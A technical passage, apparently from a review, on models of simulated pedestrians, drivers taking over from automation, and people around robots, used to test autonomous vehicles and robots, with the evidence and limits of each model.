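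Modellers can add terms for other influences. A simple term for impatience might add 0.05 to the sum for each second of waiting, so someone who had waited 20 seconds would take the 3-second gap 38% of the time.

The formula gives one decision per gap, so the simulator must apply it only once per gap. If the program drew a new decision every tenth of a second while the gap shrank from 3 to 2 seconds, 69% of pedestrians would step out instead of 18%. The vehicle would face a far higher share of reckless pedestrians than the original data contained.

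A term for the car's speed can reproduce the preference for faster cars without explaining it. Tian and colleagues, whose work Wang summarises, offer an explanation based on looming, the rate at which the image of an approaching object grows on the retina. For a car of width *w* that is *T* seconds away at speed *v*,

looming ≈ *w* ÷ (*v* × *T*²)

A pedestrian who judges danger by looming, the rate at which a car's image grows, will think a faster car is safer than a slower one that is the same number of seconds away. When a car 1.8 metres wide is 3 seconds away, its image grows by 1.4 degrees per second if it is doing 30 km/h, but by only 0.8 if it is doing 50. *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* (2023) also uses a visual cue to collision risk. It extends the approach to a stream of cars and adds a model of when people set off, which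 the researchers calibrated and checked on data from a pedestrian simulator.

A plain logit model predicts only whether someone crosses. It is adequate for background pedestrians and for checking whether a vehicle's driving style leaves people enough usable gaps.

### Evidence accumulation

The moment at which a person sets off also matters, because a car doing 50 km/h covers 7 metres in half a second. Evidence accumulation models predict this moment. They assume that a person gathers noisy evidence in favour of crossing and goes once there is enough of it. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, give the usual equation:

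d*D* = drift × d*t* + σ d*W*

*D* is the evidence so far, the drift is the average rate at which it grows, and σ d*W* is random noise. At each small time step, a simulator adds the drift multiplied by the length of the step, plus a random amount, to *D* and checks whether *D* has reached a boundary. When it has, the pedestrian has decided and starts walking after a short delay that represents the time needed to see and move.

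In traffic, the drift changes as the car moves. Suppose, for example, that the boundary is 1 and the drift is half the amount by which the time to arrival exceeds 3 seconds. If a car is 6 seconds away, the drift starts at 1.5 per second, and without noise the pedestrian decides to cross after about three-quarters of a second. If the car is 4 seconds away, the drift starts at 0.5 and falls to zero within a second. Without noise, the evidence peaks at 0.25 and then falls, so the pedestrian would cross only if noise raised it to the boundary. If the car then brakes to give way, its time to arrival grows, the drift becomes positive again and the pedestrian crosses late. Crossing times in front of yielding cars therefore form two clusters, one for people who go early and one for people who wait until the car has almost stopped.

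Bontje and colleagues reviewed 28 publications that use such models in traffic, six of them on pedestrians. In one, Pekkanen and colleagues found that pedestrians were influenced by a car's distance and how fast its time to arrival was changing, as well as by the time to arrival itself. A display on the car announcing that it was yielding had the same effect as adding a fixed amount to the evidence. In another, Ma and colleagues represented mental load as a weaker response to the evidence, and recordings of brain activity supported this. A tester could use the same adjustment to simulate a preoccupied pedestrian. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a version for groups, in which each person takes account of the decisions made before theirs.

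The evidence for these models is weaker than one would expect from the number of publications. Most of the 28 did not test their model beyond the data used to fit it, and 23 share at least one author with the review. When Tian and colleagues reused a crossing model in 2025 without refitting it, it matched human behaviour in fewer conditions than a rival choice model with a perceptual threshold. The crossing models also cover only the decision to set off. The accumulation ends at that point, so the simulated pedestrian cannot then turn back.

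### Pedestrians and vehicles as players

Logit and accumulator models take the car's movement as given. But the driver is also watching the pedestrian, and each may slow down or keep going depending on what they expect the other to do. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, can represent this interaction.

*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) models a pedestrian deciding whether to cross where there is no zebra crossing. The payoff for crossing is the car's arrival time minus the time the pedestrian needs to cross, which is about 2.67 seconds. If the car would arrive in 2 seconds at its present speed, the payoff is −0.67, but if it would brake and arrive in 3.5 seconds, the payoff is +0.83. The decision therefore depends on whether the pedestrian expects the car to brake.

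The game of chicken shows what happens when both sides reason this way. Suppose that a player who yields loses 1 point, a player who goes while the other yields loses nothing, and each player loses 100 points in a crash. If the other player goes with probability *p*, a player who goes loses 100 × *p* points on average, so the two choices are equally good when *p* is 1%. In the balanced outcome, each player goes 1% of the time and they crash in one encounter out of 10,000. But if the vehicle's software always yields, the pedestrian loses nothing by always going, and the vehicle may struggle to get down a busy street.

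Fox and colleagues' Sequential Chicken repeats this choice as the pedestrian and vehicle approach each other. According to *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), each player can slow down or continue at every step. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), people encountered a physical autonomous vehicle in a controlled experiment, and their yielding followed the S-shaped curve the model predicts. A logit model also produces an S-shaped curve, so the shape alone is weak evidence that people reason strategically.

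The 2020 survey describes a game by Johora and Müller in which the pedestrian can also swerve. It is combined with a social force model, which treats people like particles that repel one another. Wang objects that game-theoretic models simplify perception and movement. Even a 2025 model that relaxes the assumption of perfect rationality gives pedestrians perfect information and a small set of walking speeds. Games are most useful for testing whether pedestrians can take advantage of a vehicle that yields too predictably, and much less useful for testing the effects of misjudged speed.

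### The Leeds model

Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration*, asked how many psychological theories a model must combine to reproduce five behaviours observed in real traffic. Drivers speed up to claim priority, or brake harder than necessary and stop short to invite a pedestrian to cross. Pedestrians hesitate in front of cars that yield and in front of cars that don't, and they begin to cross before a yielding car has fully stopped. The team built a simple model of both road users, added different combinations of theories, and ran each version with up to 100,000 combinations of settings to see which behaviours it could produce.

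The simplest version chose each change of speed by looking half a second ahead. It produced early starts and hesitation in front of yielding cars, but nothing else on the list. The team then added a theory of mind, which let each road user estimate the other's intentions. In some versions, pedestrians then hesitated in front of cars that kept going, but no driver stopped short, because a driver looking only half a second ahead cannot foresee that braking harder would persuade the pedestrian to go sooner. Drivers stopped short, and sped up slightly to claim priority, only when they weighed the long-term value of going first or second and considered how they would influence the pedestrian.

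In that version, the pedestrian no longer hesitated in front of cars that kept going, but adding noise to the pedestrian's vision restored the hesitation. The pedestrian is as likely to overestimate a car's arrival time as to underestimate it, but a car that arrives early could hit the pedestrian, while a late one has almost no effect on them. Underestimating the arrival time therefore lowers the estimated value of crossing much more than overestimating it raises that value, so the pedestrian slows down. Adding noise directly to the estimated values did not have this effect.

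In the final model, each road user sees the other's position with some error. A Kalman filter combines these noisy observations into a running estimate of the other's position and speed. The road user uses this estimate to judge what the other will probably do and to assign a value to each possible change in its own speed. It changes speed only when the accumulated value of doing so clearly exceeds that of carrying on as before.

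The team compared the model with people in two experiments. In the first, 60 people in a walk-in pedestrian simulator decided whether to cross between two approaching cars, over 7,200 trials. When the second car yielded, their crossing times formed the two clusters described above. Only versions of the model with both the filter and evidence accumulation predicted these clusters, and the team used this result to choose the final model. The second experiment was a stricter test because the team had not fitted the model to its data. It linked the pedestrian simulator to a driving simulator, and 32 pairs of people met in 1,280 encounters, with and without a zebra crossing. The model predicted well how the zebra crossing and the car's initial time gap affected who went first.

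Markkula and colleagues acknowledge that entirely different theories might explain the same results equally well. Some versions of the model got stuck at a standstill, and the team excluded them from the comparisons. The model covers one pedestrian and one car on straight paths that cross, and extending it to several lanes would take a lot of work.

### CARLA's built-in walker

CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, has much simpler pedestrians by default. It steers them with a path-finding library called Recast & Detour. According to CARLA's *Generate Pedestrian Navigation*, they walk freely on pavements and use pedestrian crossings as a second option. In one version of the code, one random draw per pedestrian determines whether that pedestrian may cross roads at all, and the tester sets the probability.

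According to Wang, a walker whose route crosses a road heads for its destination, stops if it detects a vehicle nearby in its path, and walks on when the vehicle has gone. The walker never estimates the vehicle's speed or time to arrival.

Wang compared the CARLA walker with the Leeds pedestrian at a simulated zebra crossing. A vehicle approached at 30 km/h from 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds away, driven by either CARLA's own driving program or Autoware, an open-source self-driving software package. Wang ran each combination 20 times. The Leeds pedestrian had no collisions. It crossed first in about 10% of runs at 6 seconds and in almost all runs at 18. The CARLA walker had several collisions, mostly at 10 and 14 seconds, and its tendency to cross showed no clear relation to the time available.

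The choice of pedestrian also changed how the vehicle seemed to perform. At 6 seconds, the vehicle, driven by CARLA's own program, braked at more than 2.5 metres per second squared in over 80% of runs with the built-in walker and in under 20% with the Leeds pedestrian. A tester who saw only the first figure might blame the vehicle for the hard braking. The comparison included no real people, and the pedestrians started 2 metres back from the kerb, so the percentages are not estimates of human behaviour.

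### Learning to cross within human limits

The Leeds team specified each mental process separately, which makes their model hard to extend. Another approach, computational rationality, treats behaviour as roughly the best a person can do given the limits of their senses, mind and body. Modellers build these limits into a simulator and use reinforcement learning to find the behaviour that earns the most reward under those limits.

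*Modeling human road crossing decisions as reward maximization with visual perception limitations* (2023) applied this to a pedestrian with noisy vision whose only choice was whether to go. Wang and colleagues developed it into a model that reproduced the effects of the car's time to arrival and speed. They interpret these effects as a sensible adaptation to uncertain vision. The model still covered only one lane and one car. The Aalto-led team extended the approach to several lanes and to the whole crossing, and their pedestrian model runs in CARLA.

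The Aalto pedestrian detects only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, up to 70 metres away. The model adds random error to the visual angle used to judge distance, so the error in metres is roughly four times as large for a car twice as far away. A Kalman filter turns these measurements into estimates of each vehicle's position, speed and acceleration. The model also gives the pedestrian its own speed, the layout of the crossing and how long it has been there, but no information about traffic lights.

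Every 0.3 seconds, the simulated pedestrian chooses one of four actions: stop, walk at 1.2 metres per second, run at 3, or step back at 2. A change of action takes effect after a random delay that averages 0.35 seconds. If a car starts to speed up just after a decision, the pedestrian may take around 0.65 seconds to respond, during which a car doing 50 km/h travels 9 metres.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
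| Reaching the other side | +40 |
| Each 1% of the crossing completed | +0.05 |
| Being hit | −120 |
| Coming within 3 m of a vehicle without being hit | −3 |
| Each 0.1 s that passes | −0.02 |
| Running | −0.5 |
| Stepping back | −0.1 |

The pedestrian learned by trial and error at randomly chosen crossings on one CARLA map, among 35 to 45 vehicles with target speeds of 20 to 50 km/h. The researchers set the vehicles not to yield to pedestrians, so that the pedestrian could not rely on them to stop, but the vehicles still slowed for traffic lights and queues.

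The rewards imply a pedestrian willing to take risks that few real people would knowingly accept. The pedestrian loses 2 points by waiting 10 seconds and about 160 by being hit instead of arriving. It therefore gains on average by saving 10 seconds if this raises its chance of being hit by less than about 1.25 percentage points. The training method also favours earlier rewards, which raises this threshold.

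#### Tests of the Aalto model

*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* reports that the trained pedestrian reproduced all ten behaviours. The evidence is strongest for the four that involve a car's speed, time to arrival and braking. The researchers tested each of these under controlled conditions, with 100 trials per condition, and compared the results with data from people. The effects ran in the same direction as in people, although the exact times differed.

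The test of impatience is weaker. The researchers repeatedly offered the pedestrian a gap that it had at first refused, and found that the proportion of trials in which it had crossed rose over time. But that proportion can never fall, and it would rise even without impatience. A pedestrian with a constant one-in-five chance of taking each gap would have crossed by the fifth gap in two-thirds of trials. Impatience would mean that pedestrians who were still waiting became more likely to take the next gap.

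The remaining behaviours come from 6,000 runs in ordinary simulated traffic. Hesitation, turning back and rolling crossing became more common in denser traffic, while the increase in running was slight and statistically weak. However, the researchers measured density by counting the vehicles that passed within 15 metres of the crossing during the run. A pedestrian who hesitates for longer lets more vehicles pass, so hesitation can move a run into a denser category. Fixing the traffic flow in advance would remove this problem.

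Over 10,000 runs, the new model's pedestrian crossed successfully in 82.3%, was hit in 7.5% and ran out of time in the rest. CARLA's walker was hit in 23.3% of runs in the same setting. The new model is a clear improvement, but its pedestrian is still hit about once in every 13 runs, far more often than a real person crossing a street. Testers should not treat its collision rate as a forecast, and should check whether the vehicle's driving or a reckless step by the pedestrian caused each collision.

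On a map it had not seen before, the pedestrian succeeded almost as often, in 82.1% of runs, but vehicles hit it in 9.5%. Further training there raised its success rate to 86.3% and cut collisions to 8.2%. The researchers also continued the training in lighter, slower traffic, with drivers who yielded more. The pedestrian then hesitated, ran and turned back less often, and crossed more smoothly. Only the drivers' norms had changed, though the researchers present this as adaptation to local norms. Simulating local pedestrian habits, such as a willingness to cross against a red light, would require data about people who live there.

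### What matching known behaviour proves

The table shows which of the ten behaviours each model reproduces, in the Aalto-led team's judgement. The computational rationality column refers to Wang and colleagues' single-lane model.

| Behaviour | Logit | Evidence accumulation | Computational rationality, 2025 | CARLA walker | Aalto model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitation | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
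| Impatience | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Longer time to arrival | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Faster car, same time to arrival | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Slower approach when yielding | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Stopping further away | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Turning back | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Running or stepping back | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Crossing in one go | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
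| Rolling crossing | – | – | – | – | Yes |

The comparison leaves out game-theoretic models and the Leeds model. Game-theoretic models like those above represent the choice between going and yielding, but not impatience or lane-by-lane crossing. The Leeds model covers hesitation and early starts in front of yielding cars, but not multi-lane roads. The Leeds list also includes drivers who stop short to invite someone across, which the Aalto list omits, so a model's score depends partly on who drew up the list.

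The team also rated neural networks that predict pedestrians' movements from video, and judged that they reproduce only the effect of time to arrival. Such networks can predict paths accurately on average, but Wang points out that they still fail to reproduce behaviour such as courteous yielding.

Testers learn more from a mismatch between simulated and real pedestrians than from a match. If a simulated pedestrian's willingness to cross doesn't depend on how soon the car will arrive, the model is wrong, and they can reject it for any test that depends on gap acceptance. A match doesn't show which mechanism is right, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A simulated pedestrian can be more willing to cross in front of faster cars, when arrival times are equal, because it responds to looming, because it counts distance as evidence, or because it has adapted to noisy vision.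 These mechanisms may produce the same behaviour with ordinary cars but not with a bus. A bus 2.5 metres wide looms almost 40% faster than a 1.8-metre car at the same speed and distance, so a pedestrian who relies on looming would be more cautious in front of the bus. A pedestrian who uses only distance and arrival time would treat the two alike.

A model can also show the right trend while its pedestrians step out at 2 seconds ten times too often, and safety depends on that frequency. For a test at a single-lane crossing, the Leeds model has the better evidence, because it predicted how pairs of people would behave without being fitted to data from pairs. The Aalto model is the only one in the table that makes a pedestrian run or step back in the middle of the road. It is the better choice for testing how a vehicle responds to such behaviour, but not for estimating how often the vehicle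 will meet it.

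## Building simulated users and people around robots

A model of an active driver doesn't describe someone who has handed control to automation and may be looking at a phone with both hands off the wheel. People who walk or work near robots need different models because they don't follow lanes or priority rules, and some of them share a task with the robot. All these simulated people respond directly to the system under test, and if they respond too helpfully, they hide its faults.

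### What a takeover model contains

Cars with partial automation steer and control their own speed, but the driver must watch the road and step in whenever necessary. With conditional automation, the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request. The time budget is the time from that request, or from the first sign of danger, until the car would hit something or reach the limit of what it can handle.

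McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, in *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*, divide the driver's preparation into physical, visual and cognitive processes that run in parallel. The driver moves their hands and feet to the controls, looks at the road and works out what to do. They can act only when the slowest process has finished:

takeover time = longest of (time to reach the controls, time to look up, time to decide)

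Suppose a driver needs 1.2 seconds to reach the controls, 0.6 to look up and 2 to decide, and does all three at the same time. The driver takes over after 2 seconds, when the slowest of these is finished. If the driver must first put down a sandwich, reaching the controls takes 3 seconds, and so does the takeover. A clearer warning that shortens the decision by half a second helps the driver with free hands but not the one with the sandwich. A user model that adds a fixed delay for "distraction" would wrongly predict that the warning helps both.

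The model also needs to represent attention separately from gaze. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rules for approving partially automated cars, requires the car to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel or their eyes are on the road, and to stop if the driver ignores its warnings. According to the regulation, this monitoring cannot directly detect a driver who faces the road while thinking about something else. Testers can examine that weakness only with a simulated driver who can look at the road without paying attention to it.

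Many models treat the decision to intervene as evidence accumulation, the process described above for pedestrians at the kerb. Such a model can have one boundary for braking and another for steering, so that it predicts which manoeuvre the driver chooses as well as when. Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling takeover decisions in driving automation*, fitted an accumulation model to data from 64 drivers in a simulator, each of whom faced eight takeovers that differed in speed, lighting and how fast the scenery streamed past. In their model, these conditions change how quickly evidence builds up, and driving experience changes how much evidence the driver needs before acting. Drivers who had read that their system was unreliable needed less time in the model for seeing and moving, which the researchers attributed to closer monitoring.

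The model reproduced the whole distribution of response times, which is what a safety test needs. But it assigns each influence to one part of the process in advance, so a good fit doesn't show that experience works through caution rather than, for instance, faster recognition of danger. The drivers were also young, averaging under 26 years old.

A driver who responds in time can still steer badly. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, model the steering and pedal movements of the first few seconds. Their simulated driver learns by reinforcement learning, as the Aalto pedestrian does, under three human limits. One is error in judging the distance *r* to other vehicles:

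typical error = smaller of √(σ₀² + (*k* × *r*)²) and σ_max

If the error is half a metre close up and reaches its cap of 5 metres at a distance of 150 metres, then *k* is 0.033 and the typical error at 30 metres is 1.1 metres. The driver also dislikes looming, so the model subtracts a penalty that grows as a collision gets nearer, from 32% of its maximum at 3 seconds to contact to 76% at 1 second. Every command also takes effect after a delay. At motorway speed, the car travels 10 metres during a delay of 0.4 seconds.

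Sun and colleagues designed the model to run inside a car and predict what its current driver will do. It keeps many guesses at the driver's settings and gives more weight to those that best match the steering and braking so far. In a study of 41 people, this adaptive version detected more of the hazardous takeovers, and did so earlier, than versions with fixed settings. A simulated test has no live driver to adapt to, so a tester using the model must instead draw its settings from a realistic range.

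### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest summary of takeover times, covering 129 studies and 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 mean times, which averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The researchers built a statistical model to separate the causes of this variation. Its baseline is an urgent takeover under conditional automation, with an audible request, no other traffic, and a driver whose hands are free but who is reading or watching something. Each other row changes one condition from this baseline.

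| Condition | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.15 s |
| Partial automation | 1.62 s |
| Nothing to read or watch | 1.95 s |
| Other traffic to consider | 2.58 s |
| No sound in the request | 2.66 s |
| Device in the hand | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

Holding a device adds 26% and traffic adds 20%. These effects multiply, so a driver with a phone in hand and traffic to consider needs 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 = 3.25 seconds on average. A tester can use these figures to set a user model's average delay, but the way the studies were run makes them too low. Researchers typically left participants who never reacted out of the mean. Most studies also gave each person several takeovers. Drivers were about a second faster the second time than the first, but on the road many will face a particular emergency only once.

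Nearly all these data came from simulators, and the numbers from real cars are different. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported. The difference may be due more to who was driving than to the use of simulators, if the manufacturers' drivers were expecting to intervene.

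Drivers take far longer to resume control when nothing is urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control while they were either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), and their times were longer and more varied when they were reading. Much of the delay is probably voluntary. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers who have time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat.

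### Why an average is not enough

Takeover times are skewed to the right: a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. Liang and colleagues list one experiment in which young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for skewed data, 5% of these drivers have not acted after 7 seconds, and about 8 in 1,000 have not acted after 10. With a symmetrical bell curve of the same average and spread, that last figure would be about 2 in 10,000. The two curves would look alike in a small experiment, but a tester who used the bell curve when the times were log-normal would underestimate the number of drivers who take more than 10 seconds by a factor of about 45.

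Even the skewed curve leaves out drivers who have fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from such extreme cases, and that they cannot determine a safe time budget from their data. A user model therefore needs a separate group of drivers who never respond, to test whether the car can stop safely by itself.

Takeover times also depend on the emergency, so a tester cannot draw them from one list for every scenario. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, studied faults that come without any warning. Participants sat in a simulated car that followed a bend and then began to drift out of its lane, quickly in some trials and slowly in others. They took control by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. On average,

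time left before leaving the lane = 0.33 + 0.36 × *F*

where *F* is the number of seconds the car would have taken to leave the lane if nobody had intervened. When *F* is 3, the driver takes over after 1.6 seconds with 1.4 seconds left. When *F* is 6, they take over after 3.5 seconds with 2.5 left. Drivers spend almost two-thirds of every extra second before they act. A simulated driver with one fixed reaction time would be too slow in severe failures or too fast in mild ones.

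In some trials, participants also had to listen for particular letters in a stream of speech. This reduced the average time left by only about a tenth of a second but made the times more variable. Mole and colleagues' estimates imply that when *F* is 3, the share of takeovers with less than half a second left rises from about 1.6% to about 4.5%. A tester who compared only averages would miss this increase. The true figures may well be worse, because every trial contained a steering fault and participants knew to look for one.

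Differences between trials by the same driver accounted for about 61% of the variation in delay, and differences between drivers for about 35%. Each simulated driver therefore needs a personal average delay and a fresh random draw in every rollout, rather than a constant delay for a "fast driver" and another for a "slow driver".

Better information about the driver only partly narrows the spread in takeover times. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) describes a statistical model, based on 753 takeovers, that accounts for the time budget, traffic, practice, lane and age. The model explained 43% of the variation, with a typical error of 0.81 seconds. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) added measures of how well drivers understood the situation, which cut the prediction error by less than 6%.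 A user model built on such a formula must add the unexplained variation back as random noise, or its drivers will be unrealistically alike.

### The seconds after the takeover

*Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (2018) summarises an experiment in which drivers reacted faster to a takeover request with 5 seconds' warning than with 7, but drove worse afterwards. Liang and colleagues report that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, so a simulated user should sometimes ignore such requests.

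*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) analyses 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of cars with partial automation. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off, and the driver was not turning, changing lanes or stopping at a junction. In 78.5% of those cases, time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. A test that stops when the driver takes control would therefore miss the most dangerous part of most of these takeovers.

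A falling time to collision doesn't mean that the driver is failing, however. Suppose a car is 15 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second, so time to collision is 3 seconds. Steady braking at 0.83 metres per second squared is enough to avoid contact. But time to collision rises only when

braking > closing speed² ÷ gap = 25 ÷ 15 = 1.67 m/s²

which is twice as much. A driver who brakes steadily at 1.2 will avoid the crash, although time to collision first falls to about 2.8 seconds. The tester has to follow the run until the cars stop closing.

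Wang and Zhou also fitted a braking rule to 822 of the takeovers:

braking = 3.21 × *v*^0.74 × *s*^−0.22 × (closing speed ÷ *s*)

Here *v* is the car's speed and *s* the gap, and the response lags by about a third of a second. At 20 metres per second, with a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the rule gives 1.6 metres per second squared at a gap of 40 metres and 5.4 at 15 metres. The Intelligent Driver Model, with the settings used earlier, gives 2.0 and 19.4 at the same gaps, so the two agree fairly well when there is plenty of room but diverge in an emergency.

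The Intelligent Driver Model does better with other settings. When Wang and Zhou fitted it to the same takeovers, its typical error in predicting the gap over five seconds was 1.35 metres, against 1.34 for the braking rule. The data used to set a driver model seem to matter more here than the choice of equation. But in all 822 takeovers the driver kept following the same car for at least five seconds, so the rule describes takeovers that more or less succeeded and provides little information about drivers who swerved or crashed.

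### People who walk around a robot

Robots in hospitals, shops and warehouses move among people who have no steering wheel and no lane. The classic way to simulate them is the social force model, which Helbing and Molnár introduced in 1995. It treats a walker as a particle that heads for a destination while other people, robots and walls push it away:

acceleration = (desired velocity − present velocity) ÷ τ + sum of the pushes

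size of each push = *A* × e^((*r* − *d*) ÷ *B*)

The relaxation time τ determines how quickly the walker returns to the speed and direction they want. In the formula for the push, *d* is the distance between the centres of the two bodies and *r* is the distance at which they touch. *A* is the strength of the push at contact, and *B* determines how quickly it fades with distance.

Suppose τ is 0.5 seconds, *A* is 3 metres per second squared, *B* is 0.5 metres and *r* is 0.6 metres. A woman who wants to walk at 1.3 metres per second is walking at 1.1, and a robot is 1.2 metres ahead of her and 0.9 metres to her right. The distance between them is 1.5 metres, so the push is 3 × e^(−1.8) = 0.5. It acts directly away from the robot, so its components are 0.4 backwards and 0.3 to the left. Her wish to speed up contributes (1.3 − 1.1) ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 forwards. The forward and backward parts cancel,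 so she keeps her speed and drifts left. If the robot were half a metre closer, the push would be 2.7 times as strong.

The same equation can make a dangerous robot look safe. Suppose a robot with no sensors drives at 0.5 metres per second towards a simulated man who is standing still. As it approaches, the push makes him shuffle backwards. Once the gap has shrunk to about 55 centimetres, he retreats as fast as the robot advances, so the robot finishes the test with no collisions. A real person might be hit because they were facing the other way or had a wall behind them.

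Reciprocal avoidance, the other common method, works with velocities instead of forces. At each step, the program finds every velocity that would lead to a collision within the next few seconds and gives the walker the velocity outside that set that is closest to its preferred one. Each walker makes only half the correction needed to avoid the other, because if both made all of it, they would swerve, their original paths would then appear clear, and they would swing back into each other's way.

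Suppose two people 6 metres apart walk straight at each other, each at 1.3 metres per second, and need 0.6 metres between their centres to pass. They will meet in 2.3 seconds, so they must move apart sideways at 0.26 metres per second, or 0.13 each. If a robot that does nothing replaces one of them, the remaining person makes their half of the correction, and at the next step the program assigns them half of what remains. With ten steps a second, the person has made about 97% of the original correction after half a second, so the robot still gets a clear path even though the rule is designed to share the effort.

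Simulated pedestrians who steer around a robot can also hide the fact that it is too cautious. A robot that stops whenever someone is near could be stuck in a real hospital corridor for hours, but in the simulator the pedestrians will soon leave it a gap. Testers therefore need simulated people who don't make way, which some simulators provide. *HuNavSim* (2023), an open-source tool that works with common robot software, lets testers choose how each simulated person reacts to the robot. One person may be curious and leave their route to approach it, another may be scared and keep well away, and a third may deliberately block its path.

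Such reactions need only small changes to a force model. For a scared person, the program increases the robot's push. It temporarily replaces a curious person's destination with the robot's position, and an obstructive person's destination with a point just in front of the robot. A person absorbed in a phone feels no push from the robot, so they will walk into it even when it has already stopped, as a replayed car would. The tester should count such contacts separately.

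These types are useful challenges, but a programmer chose them. They don't show what share of hospital visitors are curious, or how long a curious child stays in front of a robot. *HuNavSim* notes that researchers also haven't agreed on how to score the results, and it offers a wide selection of measures that testers can configure. One simple addition would be to run each scene again without the robot and measure how far the robot had diverted people from their paths. The sensorless robot above causes no collisions, but this measure would show that it made a man move across the room.

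### People who work with a robot

When a person and a robot share a task, each has to guess what the other will do next. *Habitat 3.0* (2023) is a simulator for studying this in homes, where robots share rooms with humanoids, which are simulated people with moving bodies. Its two standard tasks are social navigation, in which the robot finds a humanoid and follows it at a safe distance, and social rearrangement, in which the two tidy a home together. Trained robots learned to follow without getting too close, and to save time by splitting the tidying with the humanoid.

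*Habitat 3.0* also lets a real person control the humanoid with a mouse and keyboard or a virtual reality headset, which its developers call human-in-the-loop evaluation. A tester can then give a robot the same task with an automated partner and with a human one. The developers found that automated tests gave an indication of how different robots would rank with people. That helps in deciding which robot to develop further, but it doesn't show how well any of them would do, which a safety test has to measure. The human partner in these tests is also in no danger, because someone who moves an avatar with a mouse cannot trip over the robot and has no reason to flinch when its arm swings round.

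The best-known experiments on simulated partners use a version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two players share a small kitchen, put ingredients into pots and deliver soup. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah, Ho and their colleagues (2019) recorded people playing and trained a simple model to imitate them. They then compared a software player trained by self-play with one trained alongside this model.

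The self-play players did very well with their own copies, but did significantly worse with the simulated human than the players that had trained with it. A player can always predict which way round the counter its copy will go, but a person may go the other way and block the aisle. Carroll and colleagues found the same pattern, though weaker, when real people replaced the simulated human. The tests with the simulated human had correctly identified the better training method but overstated its advantage.

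Carroll and colleagues also tried a player that planned its moves by predicting its partner's. Knowing about humans helped it only when it made its predictions with the exact model that was playing the partner. A robot trained and tested with the same simulated person may likewise do well in the test because it has learned that model's quirks. Testing with a separately built model makes this less likely.

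Later work on Overcooked uses more varied partners. One method, fictitious co-play, trains a player with a pool of self-play partners at different stages of learning. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows how this can fail. A human player who dislikes onions collects only tomatoes, but every partner in the pool was trained to make the highest-scoring soup, which uses onions. So the player trained with them adds onions to the person's tomatoes, and the soup is worth nothing. The partners differed in skill and habits but not in preferences. To fix this, the paper adds partners whose preferences lower their own score.

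*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) varies the unspoken rules that partners settle on, such as which way to walk round the kitchen. In a study with real users, its player, CoMeDi, was the only one to beat the average score of 3.25 that people reached with an expert human partner, though the statistical evidence was modest (*p* = 0.045). The researchers also examined 5,000 moments from these games and found that in 2,349, one convention in the training set was more likely than all the others combined. In the rest, no single convention stood out, so a simulated partner that always follows one rule would be a poor substitute for these users.

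Despite these findings, researchers kept using the 2019 imitations as test partners. *BCR-DRL* (2024) evaluated its method with them in three kitchens, and then with an artificial partner that behaves more randomly. The second partner is a sensible check on over-fitting, but neither shows how people would respond to the new player, since the imitations were built from recordings made years before it existed. Overcooked also involves no physical risk, so it can reveal poor coordination but not whether a robot arm would hit someone's hand.

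### Language models in the user's role

None of the simulated people described so far can talk, but many newer robots take spoken instructions. Language models could provide the missing speech. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which a language model controls the robot, but a language model can also simulate the user. The simulator describes the scene in words, the language model replies with what the person says or wants to do, and an ordinary motion program moves the body. The simulated person can then give a vague instruction, change their mind halfway through, or say "the other one" without pointing.

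The main danger is again that the simulated person is too easy to work with. Developers train language models to be helpful and clear, but a tired warehouse worker may be neither. The scene description may also give the model too much information. If it includes the robot's next move, the simulated worker will avoid an arm that a real worker would not have seen coming. The description should contain only what the person could see, hear or remember at that moment.

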